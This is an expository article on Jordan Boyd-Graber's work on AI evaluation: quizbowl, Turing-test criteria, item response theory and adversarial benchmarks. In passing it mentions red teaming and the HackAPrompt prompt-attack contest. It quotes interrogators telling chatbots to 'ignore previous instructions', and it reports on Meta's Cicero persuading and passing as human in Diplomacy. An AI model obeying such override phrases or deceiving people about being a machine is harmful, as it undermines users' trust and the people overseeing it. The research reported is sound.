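# Jordan Boyd-Graber's public teaching, lectures and commentary on AI evaluation

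## Who Jordan Boyd-Graber is and where he speaks to the public

Jordan Boyd-Graber is a computer scientist who studies how computers process human language, especially how they answer questions. Since 2014 he has pitted question-answering programs against strong trivia players in front of audiences. He uses those contests and his university courses to explain how people should test AI.

According to his online CV, Boyd-Graber earned degrees in computer science and history at Caltech and a doctorate in computer science at Princeton in 2010. He taught at the University of Maryland from 2010 to 2014, spent three years at the University of Colorado Boulder, and returned to Maryland in 2017, where he became a full professor in 2024. In 2026 he moved to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, so the usual description of him as a Maryland professor is out of date, though most of his public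 material on testing AI comes from his years at Maryland. His early research was on topic models, programs that sort large collections of documents by theme. As early as 2009, he published a paper on how people interpret the output of these programs.

He also competed in quizbowl, a team trivia game, for Caltech and Princeton, and each team placed fourth at a national championship, according to *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), a feature in Maryland's university magazine. He was a contestant on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2018 and served for years as faculty adviser to Maryland's quizbowl team.

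### Quizbowl and QANTA

A quizbowl match has two kinds of question, toss-ups and bonuses. A toss-up is several sentences long, and its clues go from obscure to easy. A moderator reads it aloud, and any player on either team may press a buzzer and answer at any moment, even in the middle of a sentence. The team that answers correctly then gets a bonus round, in which teammates may confer.

Carroll shows how the clues are ordered with a practice question from National Academic Quiz Tournaments, a company that writes questions for the game. The answer is an economist. The first clue is an experiment from one of his books, in which getting a license for a small garment workshop took almost a year. Someone who has read the book can answer there. The next clue is his argument that the possessions of the poor amount to "dead capital", a phrase that a student of development economics might recognize.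 Then comes a 1986 book, *The Other Path*, which proposed formal property rights as a weapon against terrorism and whose title plays on the name of a militant group in his country. The last sentence mentions another title, *The Mystery of Capital*, and says that he is Peruvian and shares his name with a conquistador. By then, a player who has never read a book on economics can answer "Hernando de Soto" from a school lesson on the Spanish conquest.

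On *Jeopardy!* nobody may buzz until the host has finished reading the clue. In quizbowl the player chooses when to stop listening, and this is why the buzz measures confidence as well as knowledge. A correct toss-up answer is worth 10 points. Under the usual tournament rules, a team that interrupts with a wrong answer loses 5 points and its right to answer that question. Suppose a player thinks of de Soto after the second clue, with a chance *p* of being right. Buzzing is then worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points on average, or 15*p* − 5. Waiting is worth 10*q*, where *q* is the chance that the player will still get in first, and be right, on a later clue. If *p* is 0.6 the buzz is worth 4 points, so it beats waiting only when *q* is below 0.4. (This leaves out whatever the opponents score after a wrong buzz.)

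The player isn't told *p* and has to estimate it from how solid the guess feels. Habitually overconfident players lose points by guessing when they needed one more clue, while players who never feel sure enough let faster opponents answer questions they know. Researchers use *calibration* to mean how well stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right, and a toss-up rewards it directly. A toss-up also gives more information than an ordinary question, because the moment a player buzzes shows how much help they needed. However, the final score combines knowledge, calibration and buzzer speed, and the score alone can't show how much each contributed.

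QANTA, short for Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity, is the quizbowl-playing AI system that Boyd-Graber and his students have developed since the early 2010s. It grew out of his work with Hal Daumé III, a Maryland computer scientist who wanted to build programs that interpret language as it arrives, the way a listener does. The two picked simultaneous translation and quizbowl as test cases because a program that waits for the end of the sentence fails at both. A quizbowl program has to keep revising its best guess as the words come in and decide at each step whether the guess is good enough to buzz on. Watson, the IBM system that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, could process only complete clues, so Carroll argues that it could never have competed at quizbowl. The name QANTA has stayed in use as the field moved to neural networks and then to large language models, so any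 result for it needs a date.

Most AI developers instead test their systems on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems, and the scores go onto a public ranking called a *leaderboard*. Much of what Boyd-Graber says in public is about how researchers build these tests and interpret the results, and he builds such tests himself. His CV lists a 2022–2024 grant from Meta for a leaderboard and competition built on adversarial questions, which are written to be hard for computers but answerable for people. In 2020 he also helped organize a question-answering competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. This work gives him firsthand knowledge of how such contests go wrong, and also a stake in the kind of test he recommends.

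### Courses and the draft textbook

His teaching is the fullest public record of his views. His central course is CMSC 470, Maryland's undergraduate class on natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language), which he taught five times between 2019 and 2025. The latest course page, University of Maryland's *Natural Language Processing (CMSC 470)* (2025), has videos for most sessions and labels the twice-weekly meetings "Q & A". Students watch the lectures beforehand and use class time for questions and exercises. Boyd-Graber has taught courses in this format, called a flipped classroom, since 2013.

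The Fall 2025 course spends its first two months on standard topics such as search, logistic regression, neural networks and machine translation. Three sessions on evaluation begin in mid-November. The first covers question-answering datasets and how to score them. The second covers item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' skill and questions' difficulty together. In the third, students try to answer adversarial questions written by their classmates. Evaluation makes up a much larger share of the graded work than of the class sessions. Students write adversarial questions as group homework, and for the final exam they write questions meant to defeat computers. An "expo match" takes place the week before the exam.

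Boyd-Graber also designed a graduate course, CMSC 848Q, about how and why AI answers questions, and taught it in 2022 and 2023. Maryland offered a course under the same number in Spring 2026. The catalogue entry, University of Maryland's *Selected Topics in Information Processing; Good AI Answers to Questions* (2026), traces the subject back to the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether an interrogator can tell it from a person. The course then covers why people ask questions, how to write effective ones, how to rank systems on calibration as well as accuracy, and finally questions that have several acceptable answers. The entry lists no instructor and his CV does not list the 2026 class, so the entry is better evidence of what the course covers than of his current opinions.

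The dates of his recorded lectures also need care, because he reuses the recordings. In 2021 he taught a graduate course, *CMSC 723 / LING 723 / INST 735*, with the linguist Philip Resnik. The course page assigns a lecture on "How to take a course with Jordan", with a note to ignore the part about nametags, which he had recorded before the pandemic moved the class to Zoom. A video on a 2025 syllabus may also be several years older than the syllabus.

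The same goes for his draft textbook, *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, whose chapters are free online. He jokes in a margin note that nobody is likely to be reading the book in print. In the fourth chapter, *The Cranfield Paradigm*, Boyd-Graber tells the reader about "my goal in this video" and later returns to a comedy routine that he "started this video with". He most likely turned lecture scripts into chapters and has not finished editing them.

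Boyd-Graber's use of Abbott and Costello's "Who's on First?" gives a fair idea of how he teaches. In the routine, Costello keeps asking for the name of a baseball player whose name is Who. Boyd-Graber presents it as the state of the art in human question answering in the mid-twentieth century, then compares it with a real 1961 program that answered questions about baseball. When asked where the Red Sox played on July 7, the program filled in a small form (team: Red Sox; month: July; day: 7; place: unknown) and looked for matching games in its database. It worked well within those limits, but its designers had fixed in advance how it would interpret a word like "who", so it would have made Costello's mistake every time. The comparison shows students why early systems were brittle.

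Other chapters take up Watson's *Jeopardy!* win, comparisons of human and computer skill, and what a system should do when a question is ambiguous.

### Matches, talks and interviews

In *The Turing Test*, the third chapter of the textbook, Boyd-Graber gives his reason for testing AI in front of an audience. Judges who watch many such games get better at telling people from computers, and the designers have to improve their computers in response. He adds that the public has an interest in seeing the tests, because open contests help keep the interrogators and the companies that sell AI honest.

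Boyd-Graber's CV lists eight exhibition matches between 2014 and 2018, including one in Seattle in 2015 against the *Jeopardy!* champion Ken Jennings. In several of the others, the machine player was a separate system called OUSIA. The humans have won some of his public matches and lost others. The University of Maryland department notice *Associate Professor Jordan Boyd-Graber to appear on Jeopardy on September 26th 2018* (2018) describes a larger competition he planned to hold at Maryland that December. It was to recognize the best human teams, the best computer systems and the best writers of questions that would entertain and challenge people while stumping the machines. Honoring question writers is unusual for an AI competition, and it fits his view that the questions deserve as much scrutiny as the systems.

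His talks reach a wider range of people than his courses do. In 2020 he spoke to an association of science and mathematics teachers about why question answering might benefit from being more like a game show. Starting in 2021, he gave several audiences a talk on two competing reasons for asking a computer questions, which a University of Maryland summary describes as serving the user and exploring intelligence. He spoke to congressional staff about generative AI in 2023, and in 2025 he gave a talk called "The Questions Computers (still) can't Answer" at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington.

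The interviews are more friendly than probing. Much of the press coverage on his CV comes from university offices, and the 2018 notice links to the computer science department's podcast, on which he talked about *Jeopardy!* and QANTA with Eric Wallace, a Maryland senior in computer engineering. Carroll's feature is more substantial and quotes several colleagues and former students, but it also comes from Boyd-Graber's employer at the time. In it, Daumé says Boyd-Graber's biggest academic flaw is that he is bad at bragging about himself. Pieces like these are good sources for what Boyd-Graber thinks, but the research papers and the work of people outside his group are better sources for whether he is right.

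He attaches what he calls an "accessible abstract" to many recent entries on his publication list. Each is a few plain sentences for readers who will not open a research paper. The one for a 2026 paper on human and AI teamwork describes how the researchers built a trivia game in which people could let an AI buzz in for them, then measured who worked well with the computer and what drove their trust in it.

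He has published little signed commentary beyond this. His CV lists a personal website, boydgraber.org, but no blog. The closest thing to one is his writing on the question-and-answer site Quora, which named him a Top Writer each year from 2016 to 2018. *Slate* and *Newsweek* both republished one of his answers in 2016, but it was about the politics of university professors, not AI evaluation. Readers have to piece together his case from lectures, chapters and talks he prepared for different audiences over more than a decade.

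### Three recurring claims

Boyd-Graber gives three pieces of advice throughout this material. The first is to know why you are asking a computer a question. Someone who wants a fact and someone who wants to find out how intelligent the computer is may type the same words, but they need different questions and different ways of scoring the answers. His talk on the two rival reasons covers this, as does much of the textbook.

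He also tells people to write better questions. A benchmark with thousands of items can still reveal little if the items are ambiguous or every system gets them right. This is the point of the adversarial homework in CMSC 470 and of honoring question writers at a tournament.

The last is to measure confidence as well as accuracy. In 2024 he gave a talk at Tsinghua University called "AI's Certain Uncertainty Problem", about a problem that quizbowl players also face when deciding whether to buzz. A system that is usually right can still do harm if it sounds equally sure when it is wrong, because the person relying on it can't tell which answers to check.

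## Two reasons to question a computer, and whether the Turing test has been passed

Boyd-Graber's advice to know why you are asking a computer a question is based on a distinction between two research traditions, named after Cranfield and Manchester in England. In the *Cranfield paradigm*, people ask because they want to know something, and a good system gives them the information. In the *Manchester paradigm*, the person asking usually knows the answer already and wants to find out how capable the answerer is. The Cranfield name is older; Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber added the Manchester name in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* (2021). Boyd-Graber ends his talk on the two paradigms, available on video from the University of Maryland College of Information's *(Video) Search Mastery Speaker Series* (2022), with a longer-term plan for achieving the goals of both.

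### Cranfield: does the user get an answer?

In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon ran the library at Cranfield, a center of British aviation research, and wanted to measure how good an index was. At the time, librarians built indexes by hand. Cleverdon reported in 1967 that a plain list of the words in each document worked about as well as their careful subject catalogs, though many librarians found this hard to believe.

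Boyd-Graber thinks the way Cleverdon tested this was revolutionary. Until then, anyone who changed a search system had to run an expensive study with users to see whether the change had helped. Cleverdon instead built a reusable test collection of documents, queries, and a record of which documents were relevant to each query. Anyone could then run a new system on the same queries and score it without recruiting users.

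The scoring uses *precision*, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and *recall*, the share of relevant documents that are returned. A lawyer looking for decisive evidence wants high recall and will tolerate many irrelevant documents, whereas someone who wants the capital of Arkansas needs one good document and no irrelevant ones. Researchers often combine the two numbers into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low.

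Boyd-Graber lists three assumptions behind the method, none of them strictly true. The first is that all relevant documents are equally relevant, although a beginner and an expert need different explanations. The second is that people's needs are fixed, so the right answer to "Who is the president?" never changes. The third is that somebody can find the right answers among thousands or millions of documents. In 1968 a critic named Cuadra objected that needs differ between users, and even for one user on different days. He warned information scientists against repeating a mistake of psychologists, who for a time had attended "not to what was important, but to what was measurable".

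Boyd-Graber replies that the assumptions mostly hold on average. He doesn't argue this in detail, but one reason to expect it is that a few wrong relevance judgments won't change which of two systems scores higher unless they favor one of them. He relies mainly on the method's record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology built larger collections year after year for the TREC competitions, and Google used the same kind of evaluation internally. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber cite an estimate that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours on web searches between 1999 and 2009.

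He also thinks the method has done some harm. Developers overfit, tuning their systems to a known collection until the scores no longer predict performance elsewhere. The queries come mostly from rich people in Western countries, who have learned over decades to ask the kind of question that search engines handle well. Many people who build question-answering systems never watch a real user try one.

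### Manchester: how good is the answerer?

Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber use three connections to Manchester to illustrate three reasons for asking a question when you already know the answer. Alan Turing was working at the University of Manchester when he proposed his test of machine intelligence, in which an interrogator asks questions to probe a machine. The city is also the home of *University Challenge*, a television quiz between universities, where the host asks questions to compare contestants. The Sphinx was the symbol of the city's old regiment, and on their reading of the myth, its question taught Oedipus something about himself.

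The two paradigms can treat the same question differently. One of the paper's examples, "When did Raphael paint the Mona Lisa?", contains a mistake, because Leonardo da Vinci painted it. A Cranfield researcher includes the question because a real person typed it into a search engine. If 12 pages in the test collection correctly say who painted the picture and when, and a search engine returns 10 pages that include 6 of those 12, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.55. If the system answers directly instead, the best answer corrects the mistake and says when Leonardo painted it, because the person presumably wants to know about the painting.

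A Manchester examiner could ask the same question as a trap. The examiner would put it to people and machines, credit only those who reject the premise, and compare the results. If every contestant caught the mistake, the examiner would drop the question because it would no longer separate strong contestants from weak ones, but a search company would keep it as long as people kept typing it.

This is why Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber think researchers should choose a paradigm before they choose questions. They give SQuAD, a well-known reading-comprehension benchmark, as an example of what happens otherwise. The paid online workers who wrote its questions could see the answers, as quiz writers can, but they worked quickly and with less care than quiz writers do. Other researchers later found shortcuts that let systems score well without much understanding.

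The paradigms overlap. A system that can handle misspelled questions serves its users better and behaves more like a person, who can understand a question despite a typo.

### What Boyd-Graber counts as a Turing test

The Turing test is the model for the Manchester paradigm, and Boyd-Graber's draft textbook says flatly that no computer has passed it. Turing started from a parlor game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes Turing's view that the woman's best strategy "is probably to give truthful answers". Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the usual reading, the interrogator has to tell a human from a machine.

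Boyd-Graber explains that the Turing test uses conversation because engineers could pass a test of one skill, such as chess, with a machine that did nothing else. Questions can be about anything, so answering them requires something more general. From this he draws three conditions for the test: a skilled interrogator, an unrestricted domain, and knowledge that you are playing the game. He uses these conditions to reject several famous claims that the test has been passed.

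Kenneth Colby wrote the program PARRY to imitate a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, and psychiatrists could not tell it from real patients. Boyd-Graber says they were the wrong judges despite their expertise, because doctors may not ask a patient probing questions that could do harm. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) instead argues that the psychiatrists could not ask any questions because they were reading transcripts, and that the program's failures looked like symptoms because real paranoid patients also dodge questions and change the subject. If Shieber is right, better judges alone would not have fixed the experiment.

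The Loebner Prize, an annual contest, broke more of the rules. Shieber was a referee at the first one, held in Boston in 1991. Each conversation had to stay on one topic, and the organizers banned "trickery or guile". They advertised in a newspaper for judges without special expertise in computer science. Equipment trouble cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", which made nonsense look intentional, and five of the ten judges took the program for a human. Its creator told Shieber that he would have unmasked it by typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, which the rules did not allow. Boyd-Graber's objection about narrow topics applies only to the early contests, because the organizers had dropped the topic limit by the late 1990s, according to *Human-Computer Conversation*.

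Google Duplex phones restaurants to make reservations, in a voice that says "um" and pauses like a person. The workers who answer often don't know they are talking to a machine. Boyd-Graber doesn't count this as passing the Turing test, because the judge has to know that they are deciding whether the speaker is a person or a machine.

### The impersonation version and the Chinese Room

Boyd-Graber prefers a version of the test that most people have forgotten. Sterrett (2000), in *Turing's two tests for intelligence*, argues that Turing's paper, read literally, describes two tests. In the forgotten one, a man and a computer each try to pass as a woman, and the experimenter compares how often each succeeds.

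Boyd-Graber likes this because it gives both contestants the same difficult job. In the usual test the human only has to be honest, which takes no skill. To impersonate someone, you have to work out what the interrogator expects that person to know and keep the story consistent under questioning. The score is also more useful. If men fooled the interrogator in 30% of games and a computer improved from 10% one year to 20% the next, the experimenter could measure the progress even though the computer still lost. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* supports the idea that Turing had a comparison in mind, since he asked whether the interrogator would be wrong "as often" with the computer as in the game between a man and a woman.

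Boyd-Graber admits that nobody has standardized this version and that the interrogator should probably always be a woman. He suggests that an American posing as a Briton would work as well. He tells readers to treat his interpretation cautiously, since it suits a chapter about deception.

The best-known objection to any such test is John Searle's Chinese Room. In Boyd-Graber's retelling, a man from Omaha sits in a box with an enormous set of translations from Chinese to Russian. When Chinese text comes in, he looks it up and passes the Russian translation out. People outside think he knows both languages, but he understands neither. One common reply is that the room as a whole understands, even if the man doesn't.

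Boyd-Graber sees some merit in that but prefers an argument from Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. A lookup table needs an entry for every possible conversation. With only ten possible questions at each turn, a conversation of 300 turns could go 10^300 ways, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. No table could be that large, so a machine that gets through 300 turns of good questioning must be doing something other than looking up stored replies. This is a strong argument against memorization, but it doesn't fully answer Searle, who would say that a compact program following rules lacks understanding just as much as a big table does. The argument also depends on the conversation being long, and nobody has published a Turing test of a language model that comes close to 300 turns.

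The chapter's outline lists a section on general AI, but the draft does not include it. The closest statement of his view is a footnote in the 2021 paper, in which Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber decline to define intelligence. They would test and refine any definition through a series of increasingly hard question-answering challenges, which suggests that they would not treat passing one test as the end of that process.

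### Cicero

Boyd-Graber's most detailed example comes from his own research group. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each running a European power before the First World War, negotiate privately and then move at the same time. Players need allies to get ahead and usually have to betray them to win. In 2022 Meta published Cicero, a program that played the game in ordinary English and scored more than twice the human average in an online league. Meta reported that opponents rarely suspected a machine, and some commentators called that a passed Turing test. Boyd-Graber objects that nobody had told the players a machine might be present, and that they were busy with a fast game and weren't looking for one.

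In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, with Boyd-Graber as senior author, then ran 24 games with more than 200 hours of human play and told the players in advance that they would face a bot. Cicero won 20 of the games. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it had played no better than the humans. It also held more territory than they did with each of the seven powers.

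Tactics explain Cicero's wins much better than talk does. To measure persuasion, the researchers had players write down their intended moves before talking. An attempt succeeded if the listener then made a suggested move that was not in the original plan. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in only 10.9%. In a separate set of 180 games that Cicero played against itself, the researchers limited or scrambled what some copies could say. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centers (the territories that count toward winning), while starting as France instead of a middling power added 2.8.

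The players also learned to spot Cicero. Their guesses about who was a bot had an average F1 score of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game, which took about three hours. People who had never played Cicero before reached 0.77.

This is good evidence that warning people and giving them time both matter, though it comes from 24 games with ten-minute turns, and the software that detected persuasion missed more than a quarter of real cases. The 2024 result is also about a 2022 system, so it is weak evidence of how persuasive current models are.

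### The case that a computer has passed

The strongest evidence against Boyd-Graber's view is a study his chapter doesn't mention, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen ran the first two experiments in 2025, with 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of the 1,023 games lasted up to five minutes.

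If the interrogators can't tell the difference, they should pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B got 56%. Both models had instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. With only minimal instructions, they fell to 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, so the interrogators were paying at least some attention.

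The five-minute limit comes from Turing, who predicted that by 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast rather than a pass mark. Today's models have clearly reached it, though later than he expected. Even when GPT-4.5 had minimal instructions, the interrogators identified it correctly only about 64% of the time.

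Jones and Bergen also ran a replication with longer conversations of 15 minutes each, using 205 new participants and 396 games. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, got 59%, LLaMa got 56% again, and ELIZA dropped to 17%. A separate study, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finland, so the result is not limited to American participants.

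The evidence is mixed. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a small study of group chats among people and AI agents, the human participants could still pick out the agents. The agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans', which may have given them away. Jones and Bergen capped every message at 300 characters, and length did not distinguish the humans from the machine in the Finnish study either.

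### How skilled a judge, and how long a test?

Jones and Bergen's test clearly meets two of Boyd-Graber's conditions, because the interrogators could ask about anything and knew that one witness was a machine. So the flat claim that no real Turing test has been passed now depends on his remaining condition, that the interrogator be skilled.

That condition is easier to defend as good experimental design than as Turing's own rule. Turing's prediction was about an average interrogator, and Jones and Bergen point out that he never said whether the judges should be experts. In 1994 Shieber quoted a reviewer's list of what a meaningful test needs, which included an unlimited domain, unlimited time and an interrogator who knows that one respondent is a machine, but not a skilled interrogator. Boyd-Graber leaves time out of his three conditions, even though he complains about short conversations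 in both the Loebner Prize and the Cicero games.

It's unclear from Jones and Bergen's study whether skilled judges would do better. Participants who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate, and neither were frequent chatbot users. But these were lay people rating themselves, and they got no feedback between rounds, so they had little chance to learn. Most of them didn't interrogate very hard. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators were the few who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but Jones and Bergen can't say whether these tactics worked or whether better interrogators just happened to use them. The tactics are close to the gibberish trick that the Loebner rules banned in 1991.

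Shared background may also help. LLaMa won 65% of its games against the Prolific workers but only 45% against the students, who could ask each other about campus lunch spots and current slang. GPT-4.5 still won 69% of its games against the students.

The slangy persona raises the problem that Shieber saw in PARRY, since a role can excuse odd or thin answers. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone can't explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That is a good reply, but the real people had no role to play, and Jones and Bergen concede that people told to play the same role might have matched the machine. Boyd-Graber's impersonation version would remove this difference.

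It is also unclear how strongly passing the test indicates intelligence. One of the reasons most often associated with a correct verdict was that the human didn't know something an AI would know. In 1991, a Loebner judge mistook a Shakespeare expert for a computer because she knew too much. Bergen himself, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says of the test that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness". Someone in the Manchester paradigm who wants to measure intelligence could accept that the models passed and still want a different test.

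Boyd-Graber doesn't set a length or a pass mark for the public contests he recommends, in which judges get better with practice. Jones and Bergen list several experiments close to what he wants: tests that last an hour or more, judges with expertise in AI or psychology, rewards for correct answers, and practice with feedback. At the pace of the 15-minute games, the 300 turns in Shieber's argument would take roughly three and a half to seven hours, depending on whether a turn means one message or a question and its reply. If trained judges who could ask anything still picked the machine about half the time after a session that long, Boyd-Graber would have no unmet condition left to cite. If they reliably found the human, he would be right about the demanding test, and Jones and Bergen would still be right about the short one.

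## What he says makes a good test question

Boyd-Graber thinks trivia writers know more about writing good questions than computer scientists do. He and Benjamin Börschinger of Google Research made this case in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, presented in July 2020 at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. They argue that a benchmark with a leaderboard is effectively a trivia tournament. In both, someone writes the questions or pays for them, advertises the event, keeps the questions secret until the contestants have answered, and names a winner. Afterward, people use the old questions to train for the next tournament.

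Trivia organizers have run events for decades in front of players who complain loudly about unfair questions, and they have learned from their mistakes. Computers don't complain, so a benchmark's mistakes can easily go unnoticed. Trivia writers know how to show that one contestant is better than another at answering questions. But Boyd-Graber and Börschinger don't want every benchmark to become a quiz, and they admit that trivia writers know little about what ordinary users want to find out or which questions are hard for computers.

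### The tournament writers' rules

Good trivia writers anticipate how a question could be misread and rule out the wrong reading. One quizbowl question about the television doctor Gregory House says "He's not Sherlock Holmes, but his address is 221B", because a player who hears the address will think of Holmes. Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches, includes "what year did the us hockey team win the Olympics". Its answer key lists 1960 and 1980, when the American men won at ice hockey. But the American women won in 1998 and 2018, and "hockey" could also mean field hockey, another Olympic sport. A system that gives the women's dates loses points for a true answer. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger accept that people type such questions, but they would give a system credit for asking which team the user meant.

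Trivia writers take the same care over answers. A quizbowl writer whose answer was "potential energy" told the moderator to accept "gravitational potential energy", to ask for more if the player said only "energy", and to reject "potential" alone. Most benchmarks compare a system's words with one or a few stored answers. On SQuAD, one system led another by almost four points. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger read 100 of the questions on which the leading system had scored higher, and judged its advantage spurious on about two-thirds of them. On 56 of the 100, the two systems had given essentially the same answer.

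A tournament also needs questions that separate strong players from weak ones. Every system can name the capital of Poland and none can name the oldest north-facing kosher restaurant, so neither question helps rank them. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger call the useful questions in between "Goldilocks" questions. In their simulation, a benchmark with only Goldilocks questions needs about 2,500 to tell two systems apart with 95% confidence. If three-quarters of the questions are too easy, too hard or wrongly marked, it needs 15,000. They would keep some easy questions, since a system should still be able to say who is buried in Grant's tomb. They want editors to check the Goldilocks questions first, because a mistake in one can change the winner.

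Boyd-Graber and Börschinger say benchmark makers should play their own benchmark and keep score, to find out whether people can answer the questions. A playtest would have exposed the flaw in a SQuAD question that starts "Along with Canada and the United Kingdom, what country". A person or computer with the source text can search for "Canada and the United Kingdom" and read off the third country, ignoring the rest of the question. They also want computers compared with expert players instead of distracted online workers, because a system could beat the average person at brain surgery and still be a bad brain surgeon.

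### Item response theory

An organizer who wants Goldilocks questions has to find out which ones they are. Boyd-Graber's method is item response theory. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(skill − difficulty)))

Skill is a number for the person or computer taking the test, difficulty is a number for the question, and exp(x) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power x. *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, a paper by Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues with Boyd-Graber as senior author, uses two players as an example: Ken, who is good at trivia, and Burt, who isn't. If Ken's skill is 4 and Burt's is 2, Ken has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 2, and Burt has a 50% chance. On a question of difficulty 6.5, Ken's chance is about 8% and Burt's about 1%, so that question will rarely distinguish them.

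The software estimates these numbers by searching for the skills and difficulties that best explain the full record of who answered which questions correctly.

If everyone answers the same questions, this simple version ranks the players in the same order as their average scores. It is more useful when players have answered different questions, because someone who scored 70% on a hard set may deserve to rank above someone who scored 80% on an easy one. It also shows where a test has gaps. Rodriguez and colleagues imagine a test with easy, medium and very hard questions but none between medium and very hard. A challenger slightly better than Ken could not reliably overtake him, because almost no question falls in the range where they differ.

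Rodriguez and colleagues also extend the formula. *Discriminability* multiplies the gap between skill and difficulty, so a question with high discriminability separates players sharply. If it is negative, better systems do worse on the question, which suggests that the answer key is wrong. *Feasibility* caps everyone's chance of correctly answering a question that may have no fair answer, such as "who was the first president" when the answer key lists Rajendra Prasad, the first president of India.

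They tested this on SQuAD 2.0, with 161 systems and 11,873 questions. When they ranked the systems on a small sample of questions, the item response rankings matched the rankings on other questions better than rankings by average accuracy did. The improvement was modest and largest for the smallest samples. For a leaderboard with thousands of questions, the method is probably more useful for finding bad questions than for reordering the systems.

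### The final exam for computers

Students in CMSC 470 have their own questions scored this way. In Fall 2025, their session on one another's adversarial questions was worth 10 homework points and served as practice for the final. It also covered red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), the subject of a paper Boyd-Graber co-authored about the HackAPrompt contest.

The University of Maryland course page lists the December exam as "Final Exam (for computers)". Students choose one of three themes and spend an hour writing one multiple-choice question on paper, which presumably keeps them from trying out drafts on a chatbot. They hand in the paper, type the question into a device, and after a break try to answer their classmates' questions. A question's score is its difficulty for computers minus its difficulty for people, both measured with item response theory, so an impossible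 question scores low because people fail it too.

As an invented example, suppose we treat the people and the computers as two single players, each with their group's average skill of 0. If 80% of the people answer correctly, the formula gives the question a difficulty for people of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If 30% of the computers answer correctly, its difficulty for computers is ln(0.7/0.3), or +0.85. The student's score is the gap between the two unrounded difficulties, 2.23.

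The subtraction only makes sense if zero means the same thing on both scales. The formula depends only on the difference between skill and difficulty, so the examiner could add 1 to every computer's skill and to every question's difficulty for computers without changing any prediction. The gap would then be 3.23. To set a shared zero, the examiner needs a common anchor, such as some questions known to be equally hard for both groups, and it isn't obvious which questions those are. The choice of zero doesn't affect the students' ranking, because everyone's score moves by the same amount, but it matters to anyone who wants to say that a question is harder for computers than for people, or to compare one year's exam with the next.

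### AdvScore

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, again with Boyd-Graber as senior author, turn the gap into a formal measure called AdvScore. They put people and computers into one model, so each question has a single difficulty and both groups share a scale. Within each group they average the skill of the members who are better than the group's mean, then calculate the chance that a player with that skill answers correctly. The human chance minus the computer chance is the *margin*. The full score is

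AdvScore = margin × (1 + discriminability) / (1 + disagreement)

Here the researchers rescale discriminability to run from 0 to 1. Disagreement is how much the chance of a correct answer varies among the most skilled people, and the researchers treat this variation as a sign of an ambiguous question. A positive score means the question favors people.

They also built a new set of questions, AdvQA. In 2023 writers produced 399 questions using software that showed them, as they typed, how several systems would answer. After expert editing and eight matches with teams of trivia players, 182 questions were left. One asks what play you get if you take four away from "a group including Barnard and Smith". Barnard and Smith are two of the Seven Sisters colleges, so the answer is *Three Sisters*.

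Sung and colleagues scored four question sets using ten models from 2020 to 2024. AdvQA scored highest at 0.31, followed by TrickMe, an older adversarial set, at 0.13. The other two had negative scores, which means the computers did better than the people. FM2, a fact-checking set, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, which asks two-step questions such as the capital of the second-largest US state, scored −0.21.

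AdvQA's lead may come partly from who answered, since trivia experts supplied many of its human answers, while all of Bamboogle's came from online workers. AdvScore also uses a single scale, so if people have the higher skill on a set, the model gives them a better chance than computers on every question in it, as long as discriminability is positive. That alone could explain why every AdvQA question got a positive score. AdvScore is therefore better evidence about a whole set than about whether one question is harder for computers. The classroom exam can identify such a question because it uses a separate difficulty for each group, but this requires the anchor.

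### The case against multiple choice

Boyd-Graber's group has criticized the multiple-choice format, which his final exam uses. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue that choosing from a list shows whether a system can recognize a good answer, while most users want it to produce one. By their count, 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on a popular leaderboard were multiple choice. They estimate that only about 7% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked for anything similar, such as evaluating or comparing answers.

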